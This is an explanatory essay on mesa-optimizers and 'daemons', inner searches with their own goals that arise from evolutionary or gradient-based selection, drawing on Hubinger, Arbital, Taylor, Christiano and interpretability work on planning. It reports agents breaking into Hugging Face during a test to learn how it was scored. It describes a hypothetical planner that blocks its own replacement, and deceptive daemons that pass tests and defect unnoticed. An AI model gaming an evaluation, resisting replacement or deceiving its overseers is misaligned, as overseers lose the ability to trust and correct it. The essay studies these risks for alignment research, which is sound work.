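A break-out alone is not evidence of a survival drive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. That is closer to how the chess program protects its pawns than to how an animal protects its life.

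Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until it can be measured. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve. One useful measure would be the share of running copies that nobody decided to make or keep.

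## Can a search for solutions produce a searcher with its own goal?

A winner of the chess tournament could still be pursuing a goal, even though the tournament would not give it a drive to survive. A program that looks several moves ahead and picks the line of play it rates highest runs its own search, with its own rule for rating positions. If the tournament favours such programs, one search has produced another, and the two may measure success differently.

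Wei Dai raised an early version of this idea on 31 December 2003, asking on a mailing list about advanced AI why people don't faithfully serve their genes. Evolution had given people desires that led to children, and many also grew up with religious beliefs that encouraged large families. But birth control let people get around the desires, the beliefs weakened, and whole societies fell below replacement fertility. Dai expected a superintelligent AI to get around its built-in desires just as easily.

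*Optimization daemons*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, claims that a system under heavy optimization pressure can become an optimizer. Natural selection produced brains that plan, and at first those brains pursued goals that correlated with reproduction. Once people began to share ideas, their abilities grew very quickly and the correlation became unreliable. The article calls such an optimizer a *daemon*, so humans are daemons of natural selection.

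Today's standard terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out to replace that word because they thought it made people picture something human. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. (Whether an optimizer has to represent its objective is disputed.) On this definition, a system's behavior alone doesn't make it an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching.

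The *base optimizer* is the search process that selects a learned system, and the *base objective* is the rule it selects by. In machine learning, the base optimizer is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical settings to reduce its errors. If the selected system is also an optimizer, it is a *mesa-optimizer* (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*), and the rule it uses to choose between its options is its *mesa-objective*. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network or program, not to a smaller agent inside it. Unlike the base objective, which programmers write, the mesa-objective is whatever rule happened to produce good scores in training.

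Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so the agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and both rules earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second rule would skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

A better evaluator would not prevent this, because the evaluator in the maze was already right every time, unlike the flawed ones that rewarded cheating programs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish *outer alignment* (matching the base objective to the intended goal) from *inner alignment* (matching the mesa-objective to the base objective).

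### Why a search might favour a searcher

A base optimizer selects searchers only if they score well. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when searchers would score well. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration.

Suppose a system will face N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a system that does x bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. It has to divide the rest among the N situations as ready-made tuning. The total optimization applied to each situation is then

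(P − f(x)) / N + x

Because a bit of inner search helps in all N situations and a bit of tuning helps in only one, adding inner search is worthwhile as long as the base optimizer uses fewer than N bits to produce the next bit of it.

The paper leaves f unspecified. If we take f(x) = x² and P = 10,000 for illustration, the best design changes quickly with N:

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation with no inner search | Best amount of inner search | Bits per situation with that search |
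|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

In what Hubinger and colleagues call a toy model, inner search adds almost nothing when there are ten kinds of situation, but when there are a thousand, the base optimizer does best to use its whole budget to build a searcher. The model assumes that tuning for one situation is useless in all the others, which is rarely true. The more the situations have in common, the less a system gains by working out each one from scratch.

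Their other main argument is that a base optimizer that favors short programs might produce a general maze-solver, even if training used only one maze. Directions through a maze with 10,000 junctions must list 10,000 turns, while a program that can find a path through any maze takes only a few lines.

Some factors make inner search less likely to develop. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so searching would gain nothing there. A penalty on running time favours ready-made answers over search. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and half a search algorithm may be useless, so training could fail to reach a good searcher even if one exists. This problem, which Hubinger and colleagues call *reachability*, is less serious for networks that have room for many kinds of computation and can store intermediate results.

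When a language model writes the variations, an evolutionary subroutine can easily reach programs that run searches of their own. The model can add a complete tree search to a candidate in one edit, because its training data contains many of them. An agent that breeds programs this way will probably produce some that contain searches, and most of those will be harmless. For example, a route-finder that returns the shortest path is harmless, though it is an optimizer by the paper's definition. The worrying cases are searches whose options include actions that affect the agent or the outside world.

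### A stored subgoal and a running program

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* seems to rule out any part of an AI taking over the whole. Yudkowsky complained that people kept proposing "rogue subgoal" theories, in which an AI adopts, for example, curiosity as a means to its main goal, and curiosity then takes over. "Subgoals do not have independent decisive power," he wrote. As in his argument about Eurisko, he assumed that one decision process judges every action by its effect on the top-level goals.

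Arbital describes an AI that heavily optimizes one of its internal systems until a daemon suddenly takes it over. The daemon tries to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available working memory (RAM).

These claims are compatible, because a subgoal in Yudkowsky's sense is a stored record and a daemon is a running program. A record such as "free up memory: value 28" has no effect until the decision process takes it into account, whereas a program has effects whenever the computer executes it. The agent decides to run the program but doesn't decide each of its steps.

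Suppose an agent breeds programs to manage its memory and scores them by how much memory stays free. One surviving program contains a planner, which predicts the results of granting or refusing each memory request and picks whichever leaves the most memory free over the next hour. The agent installs this program, and the planner handles thousands of requests a second without review by the agent's decision process. Later the agent tries to load a large program to replace the planner, and the planner refuses the request because granting it would use a lot of memory. It can block its replacement in this way without a wish to survive or any representation of the agent.

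Yudkowsky's argument therefore covers only the actions that the decision process reviews. If the survivor only suggested allocations and the agent checked each one against its goals, the survivor would have little more power than a stored subgoal. It gains power when the agent gives it direct control or relies on its outputs without checking them. Eurisko's rules, such as H59, had this kind of power because Eurisko ran them as code as well as storing them as records with a Worth.

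*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* discusses a mild case of behaviour that bypasses the decision process. A programmer asks an AI the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. When the programmer asks one evening at 7:13, the AI answers "six-thirteen" because it has got into the habit of starting with a six. Yudkowsky thought an AI would want to prevent such errors, for instance by recording which subgoal each shortcut serves and dropping the shortcut when the subgoal lapses. This would also work for the memory planner if the agent could still remove the planner. But the planner is harder to deal with than a fixed habit that repeats the same mistake, because it can find new ways to free memory in situations the agent never tested.

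An agent with enough foresight might refuse to install the planner, but it is unclear whether even an ideal agent could always tell when to refuse.

### Arbital's four conditions

According to Arbital, at least one of four conditions should hold wherever an AI applies any kind of optimization pressure. The conditions are easiest to understand when applied to an agent that breeds programs.

In one case, the pressure is too weak to create daemons, and the agent reliably knows this. Blind mutation of short programs over a few hundred generations would probably qualify. Being sure is much harder when a language model writes the variations, because most of the optimization happened earlier, when developers trained the model. Organon tried only 100 candidates per task, but the first could have contained a working planner. The number of generations is therefore a poor guide to what such a loop can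 produce. Arbital's view was that existing systems were too weak to produce daemons, but that nobody knew this reliably.

Another condition is that the candidates are too restricted to contain a daemon, however strongly the search optimizes. NASA's antenna programs could only add wires and rotate, and the robots in the maze ran on sixteen numbers, so neither search could have produced a planner. Arbital suggests that three-layer networks without feedback loops are probably safe below a trillion neurons, but gives no proof. Ordinary programming languages fail this condition. Banning unlimited loops would not be enough, because a program with a loop of fixed length can still compare a thousand plans and choose one. A tight restriction also prevents the search from finding solutions that need a general program.

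An agent can also meet the requirement by understanding optimization and daemons well enough to avoid creating anything outside itself that reasons. In practice, it would have to inspect the candidate programs. Arbital warns that a rule against one type of daemon may just lead to the nearest type the rule doesn't cover. For example, if the agent rejects every program with a recognisable tree search, the remaining programs may perform the same function in a less recognisable way.

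Selection makes inspection less reliable than it looks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates contain planners and the inspection catches 99 of them. Only one of the remaining 901 programs contains a planner, but if planners score higher than everything else, that program wins and the agent installs it. The agent would do better to inspect the winner again, much more carefully, and discard the whole run if it finds a planner. Yudkowsky's plan for two screenings used the same idea.

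The last condition allows reasoning programs but requires them to share all of the original agent's goals and safety properties. If the agent has a shutdown button, the same button must stop them. If it avoids large side effects, so must they, and together with the agent they must not optimize too hard. The obvious way to meet this condition is to copy the agent, and Yudkowsky's AI starts its tournament with copies that share its goal. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine share a language model, so they probably share many of its dispositions. They can still differ in the software around the model, and a single edit to that software could remove a safeguard without lowering a candidate's score.

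For a narrow task, restricting the candidate programs is usually the most practical choice, because the agent can check the restriction once instead of checking every program. When the task needs general programs, the agent can rely only on inspection and inheritance, which both depend on how well it understands what it has made.

### Is inner search too expensive to evolve?

*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, an online post from August 2022, disputes the argument from length. Short programs are often very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is probably one of the shortest sorting programs. People write short programs because their time is worth more than the computer's, but gradient descent works with a fixed amount of computation. The post's example is a network limited to 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications per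 step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training looks for the settings that perform best within those limits. Any computation the network uses to compare options is unavailable for a better ready-made policy, so the result may be a mass of heuristics.

The post makes exceptions. Randomly generated mazes have no shortcuts to learn, so search may be the best use of the computation. A relatively small genome had to encode the brain, which favours compact methods, and future training methods might have a similar bottleneck. The argument also covers only *selection*, which compares many options and keeps one. A network could still learn *control*, which steers a single course of events as a thermostat does, and a controller can be dangerous too.

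John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he uses "search" for any method that takes a wide range of problems and returns good solutions, whether or not it lists options and scores them. He said people solving hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, which makes search take far less work than brute force. The post's author agreed that this is how people work but would not call it search, because people may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities.

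Part of this disagreement is about what counts as search. If a network can take a new objective and work out how to achieve it, the mesa-objective matters whether the network compared ten thousand plans or ten. But there is also a factual disagreement about how general a method gradient descent tends to find, and an argument about how much computation search needs can't settle that alone.

The objection is weaker against programs produced by an evolutionary subroutine. A program usually has a time limit, but nothing restricts how it uses the time within that limit, and language models learned to program from people. The post itself suggests that an AI that writes C code to solve problems may be *more* dangerous than a network trained end to end, because its code, like human programmers' code, will tend to use explicit search with a simple objective.

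### Is evolution a good guide to training?

Human evolution remains the main example of a search that produced searchers with different goals. Hubinger and colleagues present it only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that this can happen. Other writers have used the analogy to predict how AI development will go, but two critics think it is a bad guide.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly outpace our ability to align it, as human abilities outpaced natural selection. He points out that if a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the genome. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture passes some of it on. Even if only one ten-thousandth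 of what each generation learned were passed on, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

Pope thinks AI training doesn't waste learning on a comparable scale. Developers put most of their computation into a single large training run, rather than running billions of steps of inner learning, deleting the result and then taking one step of outer search. He thinks AI progress could still speed up sharply, but by a different mechanism, in which AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data.

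He also denies that birth control shows a trained system misbehaving in a new environment. The people who use contraception learned their values in modern surroundings, rather than growing up on the savanna and then moving to a modern city. In machine-learning terms, he says, they are a fresh training run on new data.

That is a fair description of an individual person. But evolution also selected the brain's reward system, which makes some foods taste good and sex enjoyable. The usual analogy still works for that system, because a search selected it in one environment and it gives different results in today's very different one. Pope could answer that AI developers write reward functions themselves instead of leaving the job to a blind outer search, which is true of ordinary training.

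Some evolutionary subroutines have an outer search over inner learners, a structure that Pope says ordinary AI training lacks. Habitats, for example, evolves reward programs and trains a policy on each. The imbalance between its two levels is nowhere near a billion to one, so Pope's argument about sudden jumps still applies. His argument about goals is weaker here, because the outer search does determine which goals the inner learners acquire.

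Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, thinks people will design the learning algorithm for artificial general intelligence themselves. He objects to the picture in which an automated search does most of the design work and produces a system that can think without further help from the search, and whose makers don't understand how it works. Automated search is good at producing things that need little computation to run but are extremely complicated, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms can take weeks to run but rest on a few simple principles, and people have invented all the well-known ones.

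Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning with training, so the engineers take the place of evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine mostly fits his view, because people designed the learning algorithm behind its language model. But he expects very difficult inner alignment problems either way, because a lifetime of learning also produces goals that no one wrote down.

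Both critics weaken the case for predictions about how quickly or how badly things would go wrong, but neither shows that a search can't produce a searcher. There is now direct evidence from neural networks that it can.

### A network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a network called DRC to play it. The network had several rounds of internal computation before each move and a memory that carried over between moves, but no one gave it a planning algorithm or a model of the game's rules.

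*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a network plans. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

To look for plans, the researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the 8×8 board, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto the square again and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. The smallest probes received only the 32 numbers that the network stored for that square, and they did far better than probes given the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

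The researchers then watched these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a short route appeared but was blocked, and the network replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, its plans became more accurate.

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the researchers also tried to change the network's plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for one box. The network normally took the short route. The researchers added the probes' learned directions to the network's internal activity, marking the short route as unused and pointing the network towards the long one. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the network then solved the level by the long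 route.

| Layer of the network | Player's path changed | Same, with random probes | Box's route changed | Same, with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The plans therefore affect what the network does. The evidence that the network evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a bad route disappeared. Bush and colleagues also found that the plans became readable at about the point in training when the network started to benefit from extra thinking time.

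Other groups have found similar results in Sokoban networks. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted a network's actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal plan. The network often moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more computation before it had to commit to a course of action. They showed that training rewards this behaviour. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces much of the mechanism, including parts of the network that directly encode a tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or later on. It also reports that the network solved 4.7% more levels when it saw the opening position ten times before moving. According to Bush and colleagues, Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence of look-ahead in a chess network but didn't test for planning more broadly.

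Sokoban is a task where both sides of the argument about inner search would expect a network to learn one. Every level needs a different solution, as in the model with N situations, and there are few shortcuts, as in the random mazes that the 2022 post set aside. DRC's repeated computation and memory also make a search easier to learn. The result shows that gradient descent can produce an inner search, even in a fairly small network, but doesn't show how often it will do so on tasks where heuristics work well.

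### Language models that plan a word ahead, or a line

Language models write one token at a time, so it isn't obvious that they plan at all. Much earlier work had only shown that later words can be predicted from a model's internal activity. A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning anything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter test. The model must have an internal representation of a future word, and that representation must cause the model to write the word and also to write something beforehand that leads up to it.

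Their simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer is "an accountant", and the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before producing the noun. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

They then broke the models' activity down into features, which ideally each stand for one concept, and found features for the planned word that were active before the article. Switching these off made correct uses of "an" less likely. Making them five times stronger greatly improved results on the cases that models had got wrong, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but boosting random features did not help. Changing the planned-word features had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", perhaps because models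 choose "a" by default.

Some evidence suggests that models plan over longer stretches. Hanna and Ameisen describe earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's next line ended in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model reached that word, and changing the feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. But when Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets, even large models seldom planned far ahead. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but the planned word had little effect on the rest of the line.

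Two other papers give more support for planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested whether a planned rhyme or answer affects the words before it, and reports implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes could predict the rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, and that this ability emerged with scale in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The probe result alone would not meet Hanna and Ameisen's standard. The disagreement about couplets is harder to explain, and may come from differences in the models or in how much influence on the earlier words counts as planning.

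A language model that chooses "an" because the next word will be "accountant" is planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, but it does little or no search. They give no evidence that a model compares several possible nouns and keeps the best. The Sokoban network is much closer to a mesa-optimizer, because it builds routes, drops some and follows others.

Even there, nobody has found the mesa-objective. The researchers located the plans but not a rule that scores them, and the definition of an optimizer requires such a rule to be explicitly represented. The planned routes end at targets, which is equally consistent with an objective of getting boxes onto targets and with one tied to some feature that targets always had in training, like the colour of the doors in the maze. Bush and colleagues found that the network still formed sensible plans on unfamiliar levels, including some with extra boxes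 and targets and some with walls that appeared or vanished. This shows that the planning carries over to new situations, but identifying the objective would require levels in which the possible objectives lead to different moves.

The language models' targets are also short-lived. A planned rhyme comes from the prompt and matters only until the end of the line, whereas the planner in the memory example applies the same objective to every request for as long as it runs.

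## Would an ideal agent have to guard against its own subroutines?

The agent that installed the memory planner may have been too limited to foresee what the planner would do. Traditional theories of rational action leave little room for this problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes them as treating the agent as separate from its environment and able to model the world in every detail, without needing to reason about its own parts. A real agent is a physical system within its environment, and its parts can work against one another.

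In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor asked whether an ideal agent would be in danger from its own parts, and tentatively answered no. She credited most of the reasoning to her fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

### The rocket to Neptune

An agent, A, wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilisation, B, and ask B for a design. B has its own aims, but it may still have reason to supply a rocket that flies, for example because the design might include robots programmed to serve B's values once they arrive.

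A might reasonably believe that asking B is more likely to produce a working rocket than designing one itself. Taylor found this strange because B exists only as a computation that A is running, so A would design better rockets by thinking about someone who thinks about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly.

To examine the puzzle, she turned it into a small formal model:

1. A rocket design is a string of bits.
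2. A design succeeds if its hash starts with 100 zeros. A hash function scrambles a string so thoroughly that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to get a particular kind of output is to try one string after another.
3. The first bit of the design shows whether it is treacherous, meaning that it serves B's values at A's expense. Let 1 mean treacherous and 0 mean honest.
4. A wants an honest rocket that works, but prefers a treacherous one that works to a failure. Suppose these three outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to A. B wants a treacherous rocket that works.
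5. B knows one working design of each kind. A knows none.
6. B sends A a message, and A then chooses a design.

B sends the treacherous design. A computes the hash, sees 100 zeros and knows that the rocket will fly. It also sees that the first bit is 1, so B hasn't deceived it. But A can't repair the design by changing that bit, because the altered string has an unrelated hash and will almost certainly fail. Finding another working design would take about 2^100 (10^30) tries, or about 40 billion years at a trillion tries a second. A therefore builds B's rocket, because getting 0.5 is better than getting nothing.

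Taylor assumes that A and B both follow causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects and takes everything outside the agent's influence as given. Once the message has arrived, accepting it has the best effects, and B can foresee this. An agent that could commit in advance to refusing treacherous designs might do better, if B knew about the commitment and preferred an honest rocket to none. If B cares only about treacherous rockets, the commitment leaves A without a rocket.

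Agents that run evolutionary subroutines are often in A's position, because selection is most useful when an answer is easier to check than to find. But a blind search returns whichever working answer it happens to reach, while B picks the one that suits B.

### What B knows and A doesn't

Taylor traced the danger to a single assumption, that B can see the two working designs and A can't. If A could see them too, it would ignore B's message and build the honest one, and B would have no influence however hostile it was. All of B's power comes from knowing a logical fact that A doesn't know. (A logical fact is one that follows from definitions alone, such as the hash of a given string.)

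The assumption is odd because A is simulating B. In the model, B starts with its two designs. If B had to find them by trying strings, every try would happen on A's computer, and A could watch for hashes that start with 100 zeros and save the strings that produced them. A would then have the honest design as soon as B did. Taylor thought an ideal agent should in principle be able to learn everything its subagents know.

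She compared this to a known difficulty that Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes. A strong agent oversees a weaker one and rewards it for its work. If the rewards estimate the work's true value well enough, the weaker agent does best by doing what the overseer wants. But the estimates can fall short even when the overseer is more intelligent, because it may not know what the weaker agent knew when it did the work.

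Logical inductors have a version of this problem. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. It sets the probabilities as a market sets prices, from the trades of many small programs called traders. Some traders have already worked out facts about particular computations that the inductor as a whole hasn't. At first the inductor can use those facts only through those traders' trades, which correspond to B's messages.

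Taylor thought it might be possible to design a better algorithm that immediately takes account of every logical fact computed while it runs. She thought this could prove impossible mainly if simulating agents with other values were the most efficient way to work out certain facts that aren't about those agents, and if there were no way to use the agents' thoughts directly. She called this an interesting failure of the *orthogonality thesis*, the view that any level of intelligence can serve any goal.

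A commenter on the post suggested a more ordinary case. Suppose an agent needs about 2^n steps to solve a problem of size n exactly, while an algorithm it only partly understands gives an approximate answer in about n² steps, with a small bias of unknown direction. For n = 100, that is about 10,000 steps instead of 10^30. An agent with limited computation has good reason to use the faster algorithm, but might be wise to treat that algorithm as a hostile agent with private information.

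One commenter replied that the agent must have some reason to believe that the algorithm approximates the right answer, and could perhaps use that reason to extract the information in the algorithm. The response was that this might take just as unreasonably long. The thread's last commenter guessed that extracting the information is probably possible but will conflict with making the whole system efficient. The commenter offered this as an intuition and appealed vaguely to unsolved problems in complexity theory, such as whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find).

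This objection is to how reassuring Taylor's diagnosis is, not to the diagnosis itself. Recording every step of B's computation is easy, but recognising which steps amount to discovering an honest rocket may be as hard as designing one.

### Can the daemon be cut out?

Christiano's *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018) poses a cleaner version of the question. Suppose you search for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and use it to predict the future. The search might find a daemon that predicts well only because it has worked out that good predictors survive. If circumstances change, the daemon may start to issue "predictions" that serve its own ends.

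Christiano was fairly convinced that this is a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter programs more weight, however long they take to run. Such programs have computation to spare for scheming. He suspected that the problem would disappear if the search selected only for computational efficiency. He asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, meaning the loop-free network with the fewest logic gates, can be a daemon.

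His intuition was that it can't, because part of a daemon is unnecessary. Suppose a circuit uses 950 gates to predict and another 50 to calculate whether predicting well serves its aims. During the search, the second calculation always outputs "yes". Replacing those 50 gates with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that predicts equally well and can never switch to predicting badly, so the original wasn't the smallest.

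The argument is closely related to Taylor's. If the daemon solves the problem, it must contain a smaller circuit that does so. Taylor's agent would have to find a way to extract that circuit. Christiano asks about the smallest circuit, which in effect allows every possible method of extraction, whether or not anyone could carry it out.

The two parts may be thoroughly entangled. In the extreme case the daemon is cryptographically obfuscated, meaning its workings are scrambled so that no efficient procedure can separate the parts. A smaller circuit might still exist, but no efficient procedure could derive it from the daemon. Christiano concluded that most of the obvious ways to prove his conjecture won't work. An agent would have a further problem, since it couldn't learn how to find a clean circuit just from a proof that one exists.

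Wei Dai raised a different difficulty in the comments. Evolution gave people a taste for good food and friendship instead of the single goal of leaving descendants, partly because working everything out from that goal would take too much computation. A minimal circuit for leaving descendants would probably save gates in the same way, by pursuing food and friends directly, even when doing so no longer led to descendants.

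Christiano accepted the point and separated two kinds of daemon. An *upstream* daemon wants something that normally leads to good performance, as a taste for food normally leads to having descendants. A *downstream* daemon wants something that good performance leads to, such as its own survival, and performs well to get it. Cutting out wasted reasoning removes only downstream daemons, because an upstream daemon doesn't reason about whether to cooperate. He thought upstream daemons were much more likely but easier to handle, since testing over a wider range of situations can expose them. A downstream daemon would try to pass the tests while looking for the first chance to defect unnoticed.

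Some problems also have agents built into them. A circuit that predicts an opponent's moves may have to contain something like the opponent. Another commenter described a circuit that takes any program as input and lists the first steps the program runs. If that program simulates a person, even the smallest such circuit will simulate a person. Christiano expected that any theorem would need to exclude problems like these, and said he didn't yet know how to state it.

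### When the smallest circuit has to learn

Hubinger, who worked on the question at OpenAI with Christiano as a mentor, argued in September 2019 that the answer is probably no. His post, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, starts from the hope behind the conjecture, which is that a strong enough penalty on computation should favour honest programs. A deceptive program has to spend time checking whether it is still in training, and an honest one doesn't.

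His counter-argument concerns circuits that learn. If a circuit only has to do a few tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples", the smallest one may simply store the answers. But the stored answers grow with every task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. If answers take 1,000 gates per task and a learning procedure takes a million, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks.

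Suppose that for one of the tasks, the learning procedure finds and runs a deceptive program. Hubinger combines all the tasks into one large task that begins by drawing one of them at random. The smallest circuit for the large task is the same learner, so it will sometimes run the deceptive program. The penalty on computation favored a learner that uses little computation, but didn't make that learner look for programs that do the same. If the learner prefers simple programs, as people's learning methods tend to, the dangers of favoring simplicity arise again in its choice of program.

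One commenter noticed that the formal proof uses no fact about deception and would work for any other property. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit that misbehaves. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a set of one. So the proof turns one open problem into an equivalent one, and the case for expecting trouble rests on the story about learning.

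Another commenter questioned that story, asking why the smallest circuit would learn at all. People use machine learning for image recognition because they can't write down a direct solution, but one may exist, and it would be faster. Hubinger replied that for some large families of problems, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, it is hard to see what could beat a general method like gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a table of stored answers would do worse there, but still expected a set of very good heuristics to do better. The 2022 post against inner search makes much the same objection.

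Hubinger concludes that penalising computation can't guarantee safety by itself, though it might still be part of a solution. The approach lacks a way to ensure that a circuit selected for efficiency will itself select efficient circuits.

A later commenter on Christiano's post found Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer and proposed a way to supply the missing part. In the commenter's example, a model makes long-range forecasts that can't be checked for years, so a human evaluator has to judge them by how the model arrived at them. If there were a safe way to search, and the evaluator understood why it was safer, they would give more credit to forecasts produced that way, and training would push the model to search safely inside as well. The commenter thought it "totally unclear" whether this could work at every level.

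An agent that evolves programs can easily apply the idea by adding a penalty for size or running time to its objective function. The penalty would count against candidates that spend computation on anything except the task. It wouldn't help with candidates that have the wrong subgoals built in, and would help only a little with those that learn as they run.

### An immune system for agents

Taylor later withdrew part of her argument. She still thought an ideal agent could sometimes learn everything its subagents know, but probably not always. If it can't always do so, the most efficient agents will have daemons and will use some of their resources to defend against them, much as animals use energy to maintain an immune system.

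She pictured an agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top, subagents with subgoals below it, their own subagents below them, and so on. A goal may become corrupted whenever it is passed down a level, and a subagent with a corrupted goal is a daemon.

Taylor argued that an agent can use at least one good defence against daemons without putting itself at a competitive disadvantage. A daemon that takes over an agent faces the same problem the agent did, because it needs subagents of its own to get anything done. It must either defend itself against them or lose control in turn. Unless this goes on for ever, it ends with some agent whose defences work.

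Her analogy was cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but it then can't gather food, and it would need protection against cancers of its own. Any animal that lives as whales do has to devote resources to defences against cancer, so doing this doesn't put whales at a disadvantage to their rivals. Taylor said that the argument was not very formal. It also concerns competition between kinds of agent. An individual whale with cancer still dies, and an AI developer with a single system would face a similar risk.

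The argument fails for agents with what Taylor called platonic goals, which concern only an idealised mathematical world. Suppose an agent cares only about what happens inside a perfect computer but runs on a real one. Real memory chips can suffer from "row hammer", in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory flips bits in the next. The agent would defend against every attack possible on the perfect computer but not against row hammer, which subagents could then exploit. More broadly, Taylor argued that some hardware faults would behave like attacks rather than random accidents in such an agent. She suggested that a general preference for low impact might help, since it could extend to the physical world that the agent's goal leaves out.

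### What layers of defence cost

An agent could also give up some efficiency for stronger defences than competition requires. Taylor worried that the loss of efficiency might be much larger than it looks. She imagined the world using 10% more resources to guard against takeover by nations, each nation using 10% more to guard against its cities, each city 10% more against its residents, and so on down to the parts of cells. The total resources used for security would rise by far more than 10%.

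The reason is that costs compound. A nation's extra guards are people from its cities, who need guarding too, and each of those guards now costs more. If every level adds a fraction r to the cost of the level above, k nested levels multiply the total by

(1 + r)^k

With r at 10% and ten levels, this is 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

| Nested levels | Total cost with 10% more at each level | Total cost with 1% more at each level |
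|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.64 |

How bad this is depends on how many levels there are and whether the overhead compounds. If every part of an agent has ten parts of its own, an agent with ten billion parts at the bottom has ten levels, and a compounding overhead of 10% per level would make it need 2.6 times the resources. If each level instead added 10% of the original amount, ten levels would only double it. Under either assumption, the factor keeps growing as agents get larger, so no fixed allowance for security would be enough for all of them. Taylor didn't know how realistic the nested picture was, but she expected its mere plausibility to get in the way of any formal analysis of AI alignment.

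One commenter took the pessimistic possibility further and suggested that it may be "daemons all the way down". A sophisticated agent could accept the risk of being overtaken by its own daemons, because on average it would gain as much from overtaking others. Agents that spent resources on strong defences would be less efficient, and in a sufficiently competitive environment they would lose. The surviving values would be whatever mixture efficient daemons tend to have, and human values would not be a large part of it. The commenter thought this was the most likely way for the orthogonality thesis to fail.

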